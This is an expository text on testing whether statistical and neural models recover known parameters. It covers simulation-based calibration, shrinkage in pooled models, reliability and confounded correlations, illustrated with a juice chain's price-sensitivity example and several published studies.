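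The range of true values tested matters because some values are much easier to recover than others. *Ten simple rules* simulates players who choose 1,000 times between two slot machines. One parameter is the learning rate, which sets how strongly each result changes a player's expectations, and another sets how consistently the player picks the machine that seems better. Recovery of the consistency parameter was best between 1 and 10, and outside that range estimates of the learning rate were less accurate too. In another task, *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) found that for most true learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate and mainly depended on the amount of noise in people's choices, which a test restricted to rates below 0.5 would have missed.

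One way to test recovery over a realistic range of parameter values is to use estimates from real data as the true values in the simulation. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) did this with the fitted values of 73 participants, simulating new data under the original experimental conditions and refitting the model.

The simulated inputs also have to be as correlated as the real ones. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) tested whether a network could identify which variables changed the effect of others. When two of these variables had a correlation of 0.99, the network found the right set in none of ten seeds, even with 25,000 time points. Simulations with independent inputs would have made the method look much more reliable.

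If recovery fails, rerunning the simulation without noise helps find the reason. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* tested how well a preference task reveals the values people assign to items. Without noise, recovery of a person's average value improved further. Recovery of the spread between items remained modest, which suggests that the model had more parameters than the task could determine. More data would reduce the effect of noise but wouldn't fix this problem.

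### A perfect correlation with the wrong values

Many studies report only the correlation between true and learned values. Suppose the juice chain simulates five shops and gets these results:

| | Shop 1 | Shop 2 | Shop 3 | Shop 4 | Shop 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True price sensitivity | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Learned price sensitivity | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The correlation and rank correlation between the learned and true values are both exactly 1, and the average bias is zero because the errors cancel. But the learned values span only 0.8 where the true ones span 2.4, so the slope of learned on true values is ⅓. If the chain doubled the price in Shop 5, it would expect to keep 22% of sales but would keep only 12.5%. A study that used the learned values to relate price sensitivity to the number of nearby rivals would find an effect one third of its real size.

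A training penalty that pulls all the shops' values towards a common average can produce this pattern. Some pull reduces the typical error when the data are noisy. Here the learned values follow the true ones without any scatter, so the compression only makes them less accurate. The chain could still use the values to rank its shops.

Plotting the values reveals other problems that a correlation doesn't show. *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026) tested approximations of a standard model of quick decisions, in which evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries. The researchers rejected one approximation even though it recovered the model's four parameters with correlations of 0.78 to 0.98. Its estimates of the distance between the boundaries piled up at the limits of the permitted range for 53% of the simulated people, and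 its estimates of the starting point did so for 85%.

### Simulation-based calibration

Measuring coverage requires a method that reports its uncertainty. Bayesian methods do this by combining a prior with the data to get a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. Programs usually return the posterior as a list of random draws.

A single simulated data set is a poor test of such a program. A correct program's 95% interval misses the truth one time in twenty, while a faulty program with enormous intervals will almost always include it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, therefore repeat the following steps many times:

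1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from it.
3. Run the program on the data to get, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. Count how many draws are smaller than the true value. This count is its rank, from 0 to 99.

If the program works, the true value and the draws come from the same distribution given the data, so every rank is equally likely and a histogram of the ranks should be flat apart from chance variation. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls above or below all the draws, and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks cluster in the middle. If the draws are generally too low, high ranks become too common.

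*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, 2022) points out a large gap in the original check. A program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes perfectly, because the true value also came from the prior. For the juice chain, such a program would report that every shop's sensitivity lies between 0.5 and 3. Its average estimate would be the same for every shop, so the slope would be 0. Modrák closes the gap by also ranking how well each value fits the simulated data. A true value fits the data simulated from it better than most random draws from the prior do, so a program that ignores the data fails.

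The standard check covers everything the prior allows, but researchers usually care about the data they have. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the posterior for the real data. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the procedure as drawing values from this posterior, simulating new data from each, and refitting the model to the real and simulated data together. The original draws should then be consistent with the new posteriors. One example in *Posterior SBC* is a neuroscience model whose posterior comes from a neural network.

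These checks test the computation. Talts and colleagues stress that a flat histogram does not show that the model is rich enough to describe the real process. Building the histogram requires posterior draws, which many networks with named parameters do not provide.

### An epidemic with known sources

*GeoID-PINN* shows what a recovery test can reveal that a good fit conceals. The model is a physics-informed neural network, which means that training penalizes both errors in the data and violations of given equations. In each region p, people are susceptible (S), infectious (I), recovered (R) or dead (D):

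λ_p = α × Σ_q C_pq × I_q / N_q

dS_p/dt = −λ_p S_p

dI_p/dt = λ_p S_p − (γ_p + μ_p) I_p

dR_p/dt = γ_p I_p

dD_p/dt = μ_p I_p

N_q is the living population of region q, and γ_p and μ_p are the rates of recovery and death in region p. The infection pressure λ_p is the rate at which each susceptible person in region p becomes infected. It depends on an overall transmission scale α and on the infectious share of each region's population, weighted by the source-composition matrix C. Each row of C adds up to 1, so an entry of 0.12 in row 1, column 2 assigns 12% of the weight for region 1 to region 2.

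The epidemic in region p depends on its row of C only through the weighted average Σ_q C_pq I_q/N_q. When the regions' curves rise and fall together, many rows give nearly the same average. Suppose 1.0% of people are infectious in regions 1 and 2, and 1.1% in region 3. With weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the average for region 1 is 1.005%. Swapping the last two weights gives region 3 three times the weight of region 2 but raises the average only to 1.015%. If the curves stay this similar throughout the epidemic, the two rows are hard to tell apart from case counts. The counts constrain α much better because it scales the whole epidemic.

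The researchers simulated four regions for 90 days with a known matrix, in which each region gave 78% to 80% of its weight to itself. They then trained the model with a penalty that pulled C towards a prior matrix. Most priors gave more weight to nearby regions, and one gave more to distant regions. The error in the table is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all 16 entries. The second column can be calculated from the formula for the prior and the positions of the regions.

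| Prior | Distance of the prior from the true matrix | Error of the learned matrix | Data loss | Learned α (true value 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible, weak penalty | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.00325 | 0.463 |
| Compatible, medium penalty | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.00322 | 0.463 |
| No penalty, compatible starting matrix | 0.099 | 0.159 | 0.00332 | 0.463 |
| Too much weight on the region itself | 0.342 | 0.341 | 0.00345 | 0.462 |
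| Too much weight on other regions | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.00327 | 0.465 |
| Wrong, strong penalty | 0.578 | 0.577 | 0.00396 | 0.468 |

A typical entry is off by about 0.025 when the error is 0.099, and by about 0.14 when it is 0.577. The data loss barely changed, so nobody could have found the wrong matrices by looking at the fitted curves.

With a medium or strong penalty, the learned matrix was as far from the truth as its prior, to within 0.001. The simplest explanation is that training barely changed the matrix. This is plausible given the size of the penalty, since moving from the prior with too much weight on other regions to the true matrix would have added about 0.25 to the loss, while the entire data loss was about 0.003. The error of 0.099 is therefore weak evidence that the model can recover a matrix, because the researchers had supplied one equally close. The run without a penalty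 is more informative about the data. It started 0.099 from the truth and moved farther away.

A second set of runs used the compatible prior with faulty observations. When the simulated reports were biased, the data loss rose from 0.003 to 0.746, but the matrix error stayed at 0.098. *GeoID-PINN* attributes the unchanged matrix error to the matrices staying close to the prior. The estimated transmission scale was stable across the runs in the table, but it was 10% to 11% too high in all of them. With biased reports, it was 28% too high.

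Each setting used only one seed, so the difference between 0.094 and 0.099 may be chance, and the error without a penalty might differ in another run. The pattern across the priors is unlikely to be chance, because the errors follow the distances in the second column so closely.

The true matrix for Louisiana is unknown, so the study there can't check whether the matrix is correct, but it can test whether geography helps to predict COVID-19 cases. In 15 counties with many cases, the researchers compared a model with links between neighboring counties to an otherwise identical model without links. The links reduced the mean squared error by 6.85%, but while forecasts improved by about 3% on average from three of the four starting dates, they got 11% worse from the other. A different matrix, inferred from time lags between the counties' case curves, did almost as well as the neighbor links,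 so the forecasts do not identify a single set of connections. Matrices based on shuffled commuting data or on distant counties did worse than no links, which is some evidence that the useful matrices contained real geographical information. *GeoID-PINN* therefore claims "predictive geography" for Louisiana, not "recovered coupling".

### Full coverage with large errors

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, used recovery to test parameters that describe language models. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in a simulated dispute over Greenland. In each round, they chose one of eight actions, such as a bilateral offer or a military threat. Adl and Williams assumed that an action's appeal is

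α × own gain + β × reciprocity − γ × inequality − δ × norm violation − η × broken commitment

and that more appealing actions are more likely. They then estimated the five weights that best explained each model's choices.

For the recovery test, they drew 100 sets of weights, simulated 40 choices from each and estimated the weights again. Every 95% interval contained the true value, but the average error was between 56% of the parameter's range (for δ) and 106% (for η). Always guessing the middle of the range would never be off by more than 50%.

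Both results are possible because a very wide interval contains the truth even when the estimate is poor. Adl and Williams call the intervals well calibrated, but about five in a hundred should have missed. If they had been 95% intervals, the chance of no misses in 100 independent trials would be about 0.6% for each weight, so they were probably too wide. The design that produced the poor estimates had passed a standard check of whether the five weights can be told apart, so the main problem may have been the small number of choices.

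The test therefore may not apply to the real estimates, which used about 9,000 to 10,600 choices per model. Random errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so they could be 15 times smaller in the real estimates. A fair test would simulate data sets of the same size.

Adl and Williams rely only on the signs of the weights and the order of the models, which is more cautious than reading the exact values. However, coverage and average error do not test signs or order. A rank correlation would test the order. When they dropped games affected by technical failures, the order stayed very similar (average rank correlation 0.967), while 5 of the 40 signs changed. This shows that the order is stable in the real data, but a biased method can also produce a stable order.

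Some real estimates had problems that 40 simulated choices could not have revealed. Mistral Large 3's weight for its own gain was exactly 5, the highest value the program allowed, with an interval from 5.00 to 5.00. The interval has zero width because the estimate hit the limit every time, not because the estimate is precise. By the researchers' classification, 317 of the 2,572 English-language games behind the estimates, or 12%, looked like output from test software rather than a real language model. Recovery tests can't find that problem because such tests don't use the real data.

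### When the recovery score is wrong

Scoring is harder when researchers must first work out which of a network's unnamed internal quantities corresponds to which true factor. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested common scores on artificial representations whose relation to the true factors they had set themselves, so any error came from the score and not from training.

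The *mean correlation coefficient* pairs each true factor with one learned quantity and averages the correlations. It gives false positives when the factors are correlated. A learned quantity that is the average of two independent factors has a correlation of 0.71 with each. If the factors have a correlation of 0.8, this rises to 0.95, although the quantity still mixes them. In the experiments, the score reached 0.97 for mixed representations. The score can also be high by chance. With 1,000 random quantities and 100 samples, the best match for a factor will have a correlation of roughly 0.37, by the approximation in the paper.

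Another score, *DCI disentanglement*, measures whether each learned quantity helps predict only one factor. When factors are correlated, it gives false negatives, because a quantity that captures one factor perfectly also helps predict the other. It can also give false positives when information is missing. In one test, the score stayed perfect after the representation had lost nine of ten factors, because the remaining quantity still described only one factor.

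R², the share of variance that a linear combination of the learned quantities can explain, was more robust. But it does not show whether the factors are separate or mixed, because a linear combination can undo the mixing.

Joshi and colleagues also describe a case where the problem is that the list of factors includes redundant ones. The factors are an electrical circuit's temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, which together with current determines voltage, so a representation with only temperature and current contains all the information. The usual scores cannot distinguish this representation from one that has lost two independent factors.

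Named parameters avoid the matching problem because analysts know which learned value should equal which true one. Correlations among the true values can still mislead them. If small shops in the simulation also have price-sensitive customers, a learned value that only measures size will correlate with the true sensitivity and can be mistaken for it. Drawing size and sensitivity independently exposes the mistake. *Ten simple rules* also recommends checking such simulations for correlations between the recovered parameters, which show that the model is trading one parameter off against another.

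### What a successful recovery leaves open

Researchers who study inverse problems, such as locating an object from the waves it scatters, use the term *inverse crime* for generating and analyzing synthetic data with the same model. In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin (2004) quotes a well-known warning that the program that generates the data and the one that analyzes it should have "no connection", but asks what the recovered parameters would then mean. For example, if the generating model does not include price sensitivity, there is no true value to recover. A useful test must keep the quantity of interest and change other parts of the model.

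Some tests generate synthetic data with a model that differs little from the one being tested. *AdjointFlow* (2026) used waves simulated with less precise numerical methods than those behind its training data, but with the same physics. *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover* (2026) generated soil data with a network of a different size and shape from the one it trained. The constrained model's error on hidden quantities absent from its training data was 0.033, compared with 0.069 for an unconstrained model. The unconstrained model fitted the observed data slightly better, so choosing by fit would have favored the worse description of the soil. The result supports the constraints, but the test covered only a mismatch in the network's size and shape.

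Recovery usually gets worse when the fitted model is wrong. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) changed six fixed rates in a model of blood clotting by 30% before generating data, then estimated ten other parameters with the unchanged model. The predicted clotting curves still followed the data closely, but the parameter estimates were more biased and more scattered because they had absorbed much of the error. In *Dyadic Flow Models for Nonstationary Gene Flow in Landscape Genomics* (2025), a simple model that left out differences between places that were present in the simulated data overestimated random variation. None of its 95% intervals for that parameter contained the true value, compared with 80% of the full model's intervals.

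A flexible network can make such errors even harder to detect. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) deliberately set known properties of a simulated nerve cell to wrong values. In the runs where training succeeded, the network compensated, so the predicted voltages stayed accurate.

Researchers can also recover a number from a trained network with great precision because they put it there. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained networks to simulate a fluid with a Reynolds number (a measure of how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity) of 150, while the documentation gave it as 100. From the finished networks alone, they recovered values between 149 and 152. This is an excellent way to find out which equation a network has learned, but it could not show which value was right for a real fluid.

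A *posterior predictive check* can help researchers find a wrong model. They simulate new data from the parameter values that the real data support, then compare the simulated data with the real data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) calls this one of the few checks sensitive to a wrong simulator, but warns that passing it is not enough. The clotting model, for example, would have passed a comparison of its curves and failed only on some details, such as the delay before clotting starts.

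### Data from a rival model

A stronger recovery test uses a null control with known values. Researchers generate data from a rival model that explains the finding without the claimed effect, then fit their own model to that data and check whether the effect appears anyway.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, did this for a popular claim in psychology. Many studies had reported that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. In the usual model, a person updates the value of an option by

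new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

with separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected. Take an old value of 0.5 and rates of 0.5 and 0.2. A reward of 1 raises the value to 0.75, while a result of 0 lowers it only to 0.4. Someone who learns this way will often repeat a choice after a disappointment. But people may also repeat choices out of habit, whatever the outcome.

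Sugawara and Katahira simulated people with a strong habit and equal learning rates of 0.5 for good and bad outcomes. When they fitted the usual model, which has no term for habit, the estimated rates clearly differed. They also simulated people who had no habit but learned at different rates from good and bad outcomes. Fitting a model with a habit term but only one learning rate to these data produced a false habit.

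A combined model with both habit and unequal learning recovered the right explanation in the simulations. The researchers then applied it to 143 participants in an online experiment. The usual model showed faster learning from good outcomes than from bad ones. This difference disappeared in the combined model when its account of habit let several earlier choices influence the next one, but some of it remained when only the latest choice could. The combined model confirmed unequal learning in only one of two older data sets.

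An ordinary recovery test would have missed the problem, because the usual model recovers unequal learning rates well from data it generated. Testing a rival model based on habit showed that the same result could arise without unequal learning, but this test was possible only because someone had thought of habit. A third explanation might still account for the data set that passed.

The juice chain can run this test in an afternoon. Its analysts simulate shops of different sizes, give them all a sensitivity of 1, keep the price at €2 and fit the original formula. The fitted sensitivity will be 2 for every half-size shop, as it was for South Street.

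## What differences between entities show

Tests on simulated shops can show whether the juice chain's method can find price sensitivities. On the real sales records, the analysts can first check for collapse, because if every shop had a value of 1.4, they would learn nothing about South Street in particular. Values that differ are only weak evidence of real differences between shops, because noise and random starting values produce differences too.

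### Why every entity can get the same value

If the learned sensitivity s is 1.4 for every shop, the shops may really be alike. But the same result can appear when shops differ. If the price hardly moved, the records contain almost no information about any shop's sensitivity, and many training procedures then return an average. A strong penalty can also pull the values together even when the data would distinguish them. And if the network that computes B receives the shop's name as well as the price, it can learn each shop's response to price by itself, so the forecasts are just as good with a single s.

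To help separate these cases, the analysts simulate shops with sensitivities between 0.5 and 3, using the real prices and the same training settings. If the learned sensitivities also collapse to similar values for the simulated shops, the collapse in the real data is not evidence that the real shops are alike.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, study collapse in variational autoencoders. These networks describe each data point, such as an image, by a few hidden numbers z and learn to generate the data from z. The posterior collapses if

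p(z | x) = p(z)

so that seeing the data x leaves the prior for z unchanged. The paper proves that this happens exactly when z is non-identifiable, meaning that the data are equally probable whatever z is. The proof is one line of Bayes' rule:

p(z | x) ∝ p(z) × p(x | z)

The posterior equals the prior if and only if the last factor is the same for every z.

Identifiability here concerns z alone, with the network's weights fixed at their trained values, so z can be identifiable after one training run and not after another. In the paper's example, a model with two groups learns from 5,000 points that come from two well-separated groups. One fit with the highest possible likelihood matches the learned groups to the real ones. Another reaches the same likelihood, but its two learned groups are identical because the network is flexible enough to produce the whole pattern from either, so z has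 collapsed. z also collapses when the data come from a single group, and in that case the collapse is correct.

Collapse also occurs in classical statistical models, even with exact computation. Wang, Blei and Cunningham prevent it with a design in which different values of z always give different distributions of data. Because this design rules out collapse in advance, the absence of collapse is not evidence that the entities differ.

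### Shrinkage in models that pool entities

Many models pool their entities by estimating a typical value and the spread around it, then combining these with each entity's own data. *Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects for patient-centered outcomes research* (2016) explains that small groups of patients often produce extreme results by chance, and that pooling helps because evidence from the other groups pulls those results back towards the overall value. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage. *Practical identifiability in the frame of nonlinear mixed effects models* (2021) points out that when an individual's data contain no information about a parameter, the estimate is the population mean. Collapse is therefore the extreme case of shrinkage.

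Drug researchers often have to deal with it because they may get only a few blood samples from each patient. Savic and Karlsson (2009), in *Importance of Shrinkage in Empirical Bayes Estimates for Diagnostics*, quantify it as

shrinkage = 1 − SD(η̂) / ω

where η̂ is a patient's estimated deviation from the typical value, SD(η̂) is the spread of these estimates, and ω is the model's estimate of the true spread in the population. Shrinkage is near 0 when the data determine each patient's value and 1 when every patient gets the typical value. Savic and Karlsson advise caution above 20% to 30%.

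Shrinkage can make plots of the individual estimates misleading even if the model is correct. In one simulation in *Shrinkage in Empirical Bayes Estimates for Diagnostics and Estimation*, a 2007 conference talk, two drug parameters had a true correlation of 0.65 across patients. The correlation between the estimates was 0.38 with shrinkage of 20% to 30%, 0.14 with 30% to 40%, and 0.02 with 35% to 45%. A real relation between body weight and clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug, also disappeared from the plot.

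Shrinkage can also make unrelated quantities appear related. In one simulation, a drug's maximum effect and the concentration needed for half that effect were unrelated across patients, but their estimates had a correlation of −0.9. In another, weight affected only the volume through which the drug spreads, but the estimated absorption rate also seemed to depend on weight.

The juice chain can produce the same illusion with its repaired formula, which has a size and a sensitivity for each shop. Suppose a typical shop has a size of 1 and a sensitivity of 1, the juice always costs €2, and South Street sells half as much as usual only because it is half the size. The records cannot separate the two parameters, so a pooled model attributes the low sales partly to each. If it pulls the sensitivity and the base-2 logarithm of the size equally strongly toward their typical values, it returns a size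 of 0.71 and a sensitivity of 1.5. The forecast is still 400 × 0.71 / 2^1.5 = 100 bottles. Every small shop will look sensitive to price, and a plot of sensitivity against floor area will show a clear relation that does not exist.

Adding more shops would hardly reduce shrinkage. In *Shrinkage in nonlinear mixed-effects population models*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2012) found that shrinkage grows when each person contributes fewer observations and when the noise is large compared with the real differences between people, but that the number of people has very little influence on it.

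*Modeling of Large Pharmacokinetic Data Using Nonlinear Mixed‐Effects* (2016) studied an anti-inflammatory drug in cats. The best estimates for the individual cats suggested spurious correlations, so the study instead used several random draws from the range of plausible values for each cat. These draws restore the spread that shrinkage removes, which makes the plots more trustworthy for the population as a whole. They do not recover a particular cat's value, because the draws for a cat without informative data come from the population distribution.

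### How much of the spread is signal

Estimates made separately for each entity have the opposite problem: they differ more than the entities do. Each estimate is a true value plus an error, and if the errors are unrelated to the true values, the two variances add up. The share of the observed variance that comes from real differences is therefore

reliability = 1 − (standard error)² / (spread of the estimates)²

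This has the same form as the noise ceiling that Nowak uses, and he cites a 1904 paper by Spearman among its sources.

Suppose the estimated sensitivities of the chain's shops have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.30. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.28, the reliability is 1 − 0.0784/0.09, or about 13%. With a standard error of 0.10, it is 1 − 0.01/0.09, or about 89%. A histogram of the estimates could look the same in both cases, but the true spread would be about 0.11 in the first and 0.28 in the second. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) subtracts error variance in the same way to avoid overestimating how much the benefit of AI varies between radiologists.

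The reliability also determines how far to trust a single shop's value. If a shop's estimate is 0.30 above average, the best guess for its true deviation is 0.04 at a reliability of 13% and 0.27 at 89%. A pooled model makes this correction automatically. Its shrinkage by Savic and Karlsson's formula, which uses standard deviations, would be 64% at the lower reliability and 6% at the higher. Some researchers use variances instead, as in *Population pharmacokinetics of treosulfan and development of a limited sampling strategy* (2017). That would give 87% and 11% for the same shops, so a warning level of 30% is stricter under the variance formula.

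The reliability calculation requires correct standard errors, which neural networks rarely supply, and estimates that no penalty or pooling has pulled toward each other. It also counts every stable difference as signal. After ten years of sales at €2, even sensitivities that only measure shop size would have a reliability close to 100%.

### Seeds, halves and a shared value

The analysts can check for false differences one source at a time, starting with the random choices in training. A parameter that the data do not constrain tends to stay near its starting value, so shops that all start at 1 can seem to have collapsed to a single value, while shops that start at random values can seem to differ. The analysts can detect this by training with several seeds and comparing each shop's deviation from the chain's average, since all the values can shift together between seeds. If the shops' order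 changes with the seed, their differences came from the starting values.

The analysts next check for noise by randomly splitting each shop's weeks into two halves, as Genkin and Engel split their data, and correlating the two sets of sensitivities across shops. A correlation of r between the halves implies a reliability of 2r / (1 + r) for estimates from all the weeks, and calculating it requires no standard errors. In the examples above, the halves would correlate at about 0.07 in the noisy case and 0.80 in the precise one.

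An effect of shop size would pass both checks. To account for this effect, the analysts train a second model in which all shops share one sensitivity, and compare the two models on held-out weeks. The models must be otherwise identical, and both need a separate size for each shop. Without the sizes, the shared-sensitivity model would predict less accurately just because some shops sell more than others.

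*Cross-validation for hierarchical models* (Vehtari, 2019) compares three models of the growth of 30 young rats, each weighed once a week for five weeks. The first model fits a single growth line to all the rats, the second gives each rat its own starting level, and the third gives each rat its own starting level and growth rate. When each weighing was predicted from all the others, the third model scored 108.8 points of log probability higher than the first. Most of that gain came from the starting levels. The third model scored 22.8 points higher than the second, with a standard error of 10.1, and this difference is the evidence for individual growth rates.

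The result also depends on which data are held out. When Vehtari left out whole rats and scored their weighings one by one, the lead over the single line fell to 7.5 points, because a new rat's growth rate can't be known in advance. Scoring each rat's five weighings jointly raised the lead to 80.9, since a rat that is heavy one week tends to be heavy the next. To test the values of its existing shops, the chain should hold out weeks rather than whole shops.

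A single shared value sometimes predicts as well as separate values. In the student data of Kostanian and Beklaryan, one forgetting rate for all topics gave the same accuracy as a separate rate for each. Kadir (2026), in *FRAC-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny*, used 676,848 answers from 1,694 learners to test a model of learning in which a network sets a memory parameter separately for each answer. For answers after a break of at least 14 days, the model scored 0.567 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Fixing the parameter at 1 for everyone gave 0.570, a difference that may be due to chance. Removing the model's memory of earlier changes in mastery gave 0.576, and this version scored higher with all five seeds. Kadir concludes that variation in the parameter is not evidence for the memory mechanism.

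However, models can tie even when the entities differ. In *3 reasons why you can't always use predictive performance*, Gelman (2015) describes models of 71 survey questions. A model that ignored differences between US states predicted almost as well as one that partially pooled the states, because such differences barely change the usual loss. If 40% of a group hold an opinion, predicting 38% or 44% instead of 41% adds only 0.0006 to 0.003 to the loss per person. Yet gaps of this size can separate states that differ politically. In 2012, Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote was 38% in Massachusetts, 41% in New Jersey and 44% in Oregon.

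The chain should therefore compare its models in weeks with unusual prices, when a shop's sensitivity has the largest effect on the forecast. The error margin of this comparison can be unreliable if the models make very similar predictions, the models are misspecified, or the data set is small (Vehtari, 2025, *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*).

### Shelf lives in a knowledge graph

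Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, planted differences at three levels and tried to recover them. A knowledge graph stores facts such as "Patient A, blood pressure, 120/80". Karhade's model learns a shelf life τ, the typical time until a clearly different value replaces the old one. The chance that a fact is still current at age t is

e^(−(t/τ)^κ)

Facts become less likely to be replaced as they age if κ is below 1, and more likely if κ is above 1.

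The synthetic graph contains 118,247 facts from five simulated years, grouped into four clusters. Each cluster has three contexts, such as intensive care and outpatient care, and each context has 10 to 30 entities with small deviations of their own. One estimator fitted the observed lifetimes by maximum likelihood. The other used gradient descent to improve the ranking of facts in searches.

| Cluster | Planted τ (days) | τ from lifetimes | Baseline τ₀ from gradient descent | Planted κ | κ from lifetimes | κ from gradient descent |
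|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent facts | 2,981 | 3,847 | 817 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Current state | 245 | 98 | 73 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Periodic assessments | 90 | 163 | 86 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Volatile measurements | 20 | 4.3 | 112 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

Karhade writes that the lifetime fit recovered the order of the clusters, but it swapped the two in the middle. The gradient-based column cannot be compared directly with the planted shelf lives. In that fit,

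τ = e^(θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂σ + θ₃vσ)

where v is how often a fact is observed and σ how much its value changes. The column gives τ₀ = e^θ₀, the shelf life at v = 0 and σ = 0, whereas volatile measurements have v ≈ 0.8 and σ ≈ 0.7. If θ₁ and θ₂ were both −1 and θ₃ were 0, a baseline of 112 days would mean a shelf life of 25 days, close to the planted 20. A fair comparison would calculate τ at each cluster's own v and σ.

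The planted numbers may be baselines themselves, since they equal e^8, e^5.5, e^4.5 and e^3 to the nearest day. If so, some of the lifetime fit's apparent error comes from comparing two different quantities. The search results are clearer evidence against the gradient-based fit. It scored 0.045 for ranking current facts, compared with 0.254 for the lifetime fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The lifetime fit also found that volatile measurements had a shelf life of 2.4 days in intensive care, 5.2 days on an ordinary ward and 25.7 days in outpatient care. Karhade reports that this tenfold range matches the planted one. Separating the contexts also corrected κ for the current-state cluster. The planted value was 1.20, and the estimate was 0.90 for the whole cluster but 1.15 to 1.24 for the separate contexts. When short-lived and long-lived facts are mixed, the old facts that remain are mostly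 long-lived, so facts seem less likely to expire as they age. This mixing may also partly explain why Karhade finds κ below 1 in every fitted cluster of Wikipedia facts.

For individual entities, Karhade reports that 201 fits gave shelf lives from 1.9 to 2,620 days, but doesn't compare them to the planted values. Differences between clusters and contexts alone could produce this range. The planted individual deviations had a standard deviation of 0.2 in the exponent, which changes a shelf life by about 22%. A fit needed only ten facts. With ten observed replacements and κ near 1, the standard error on the same scale is about 0.32, so the reliability would be roughly 29%. With a hundred replacements, it would be about 80%.

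Karhade also compared the varied shelf lives with a shared one. In 200 searches, the full model scored 0.260 and a single decay rate for all facts scored 0.015. Using no decay at all scored 0.274. With a long enough shared shelf life, every fact keeps nearly its full weight, so a well-chosen shared value should do about as well as no decay. The score of 0.015 therefore mostly shows that the shared value was badly chosen, and is weak evidence for varied shelf lives. A fair comparison would fit the shared value as carefully as the separate ones.

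## What agreement with outside measurements shows

Shops can differ reliably in their learned price sensitivity even if the values measure something else, such as shop size. To find out what the values measure, researchers compare them with an external variable. Suppose the juice chain's analysts count the rival supermarkets within walking distance of each of its 40 shops and find that the counts correlate with the learned sensitivities at 0.5.

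Unless the correlation of 0.5 is due to chance, the learned values contain information about something that varies with the number of rivals. This could be the customers' response to price, as the analysts would like to conclude, but the correlation could also have causes unrelated to price.

### Agreement that the method guarantees

The external variable may come from the training data. With the juice always at €2 and the same B of 400 for every shop, the original formula forces training to return

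s = log₂(400 / average weekly sales)

A shop that sells 200 bottles a week gets a sensitivity of 1, one that sells 141 gets 1.5, and one that sells 100 gets 2. If the analysts compare these values with the share of weeks in which each shop sold fewer than 150 bottles, they will find a strong correlation regardless of how customers respond to prices, because they calculated both numbers from the same sales. Education researchers run the same risk if they compare a learned parameter with a topic's difficulty, measured by the share of wrong answers in the training records.

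The model may also have received the variable as an input. In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) simulate more than 800,000 stretches of river with a hybrid model. Training finds one set of rules for the whole country that turns each place's attributes into parameters. If soil type is one of the attributes in such a model, a map of the parameters will resemble a soil map to the extent that the rules use soil. Hydrologists can use the resemblance to learn how the rules work, but it is not an independent check on the parameters.

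A prior can have the same effect. The matrices in *GeoID-PINN* stayed so close to their geographical priors that comparing them with a map would mostly have tested the priors. Kostanian and Beklaryan designed their model of learning to accept an expert's chart of which topics build on which, but they left the chart out because "recovering" a structure they had supplied themselves would be circular.

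### Comparing shops of the same size

A simpler quantity may drive both variables. City-center shops are often small, and city centers have many supermarkets. If s mostly measures size, it will correlate with the number of rivals even if customers everywhere respond to prices in the same way. A partial correlation estimates how closely two variables agree among shops of the same size:

partial correlation = (r_sn − r_sz × r_nz) / √((1 − r_sz²) × (1 − r_nz²))

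Here s is the learned sensitivity, n is the number of rivals, z is the shop's size, and each r is the ordinary correlation between the two variables in its subscript. If r_sn is 0.5, r_sz is −0.9 and r_nz is −0.55, the partial correlation is 0.01, so size accounts for nearly all of the agreement.

This works only as well as the analysts can measure size. Suppose they use floor area, and only 70% of its variation reflects the size that matters for sales. The correlations with measured size then shrink to −0.75 and −0.46, and the partial correlation rises to 0.26. With a hundred independent shops, that would be statistically significant even though all the customers respond in the same way.

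### Forty shops or eight clusters

With 40 independent shops, two unrelated variables would show a correlation stronger than about 0.31, in either direction, in only 5% of samples. The chain's correlation of 0.5 is well above that threshold, so it is significant at the 5% level. But suppose the shops form eight clusters of five, and the shops in each cluster serve the same kind of customers and face the same rivals. The chain then has eight independent observations and 32 near-copies of them. The threshold rises to about 0.71, and chance would produce a correlation of 0.5 or stronger about 21% of the time. Analysts who kept using 0.31 would find a "significant" correlation between unrelated variables in about 45% of samples.

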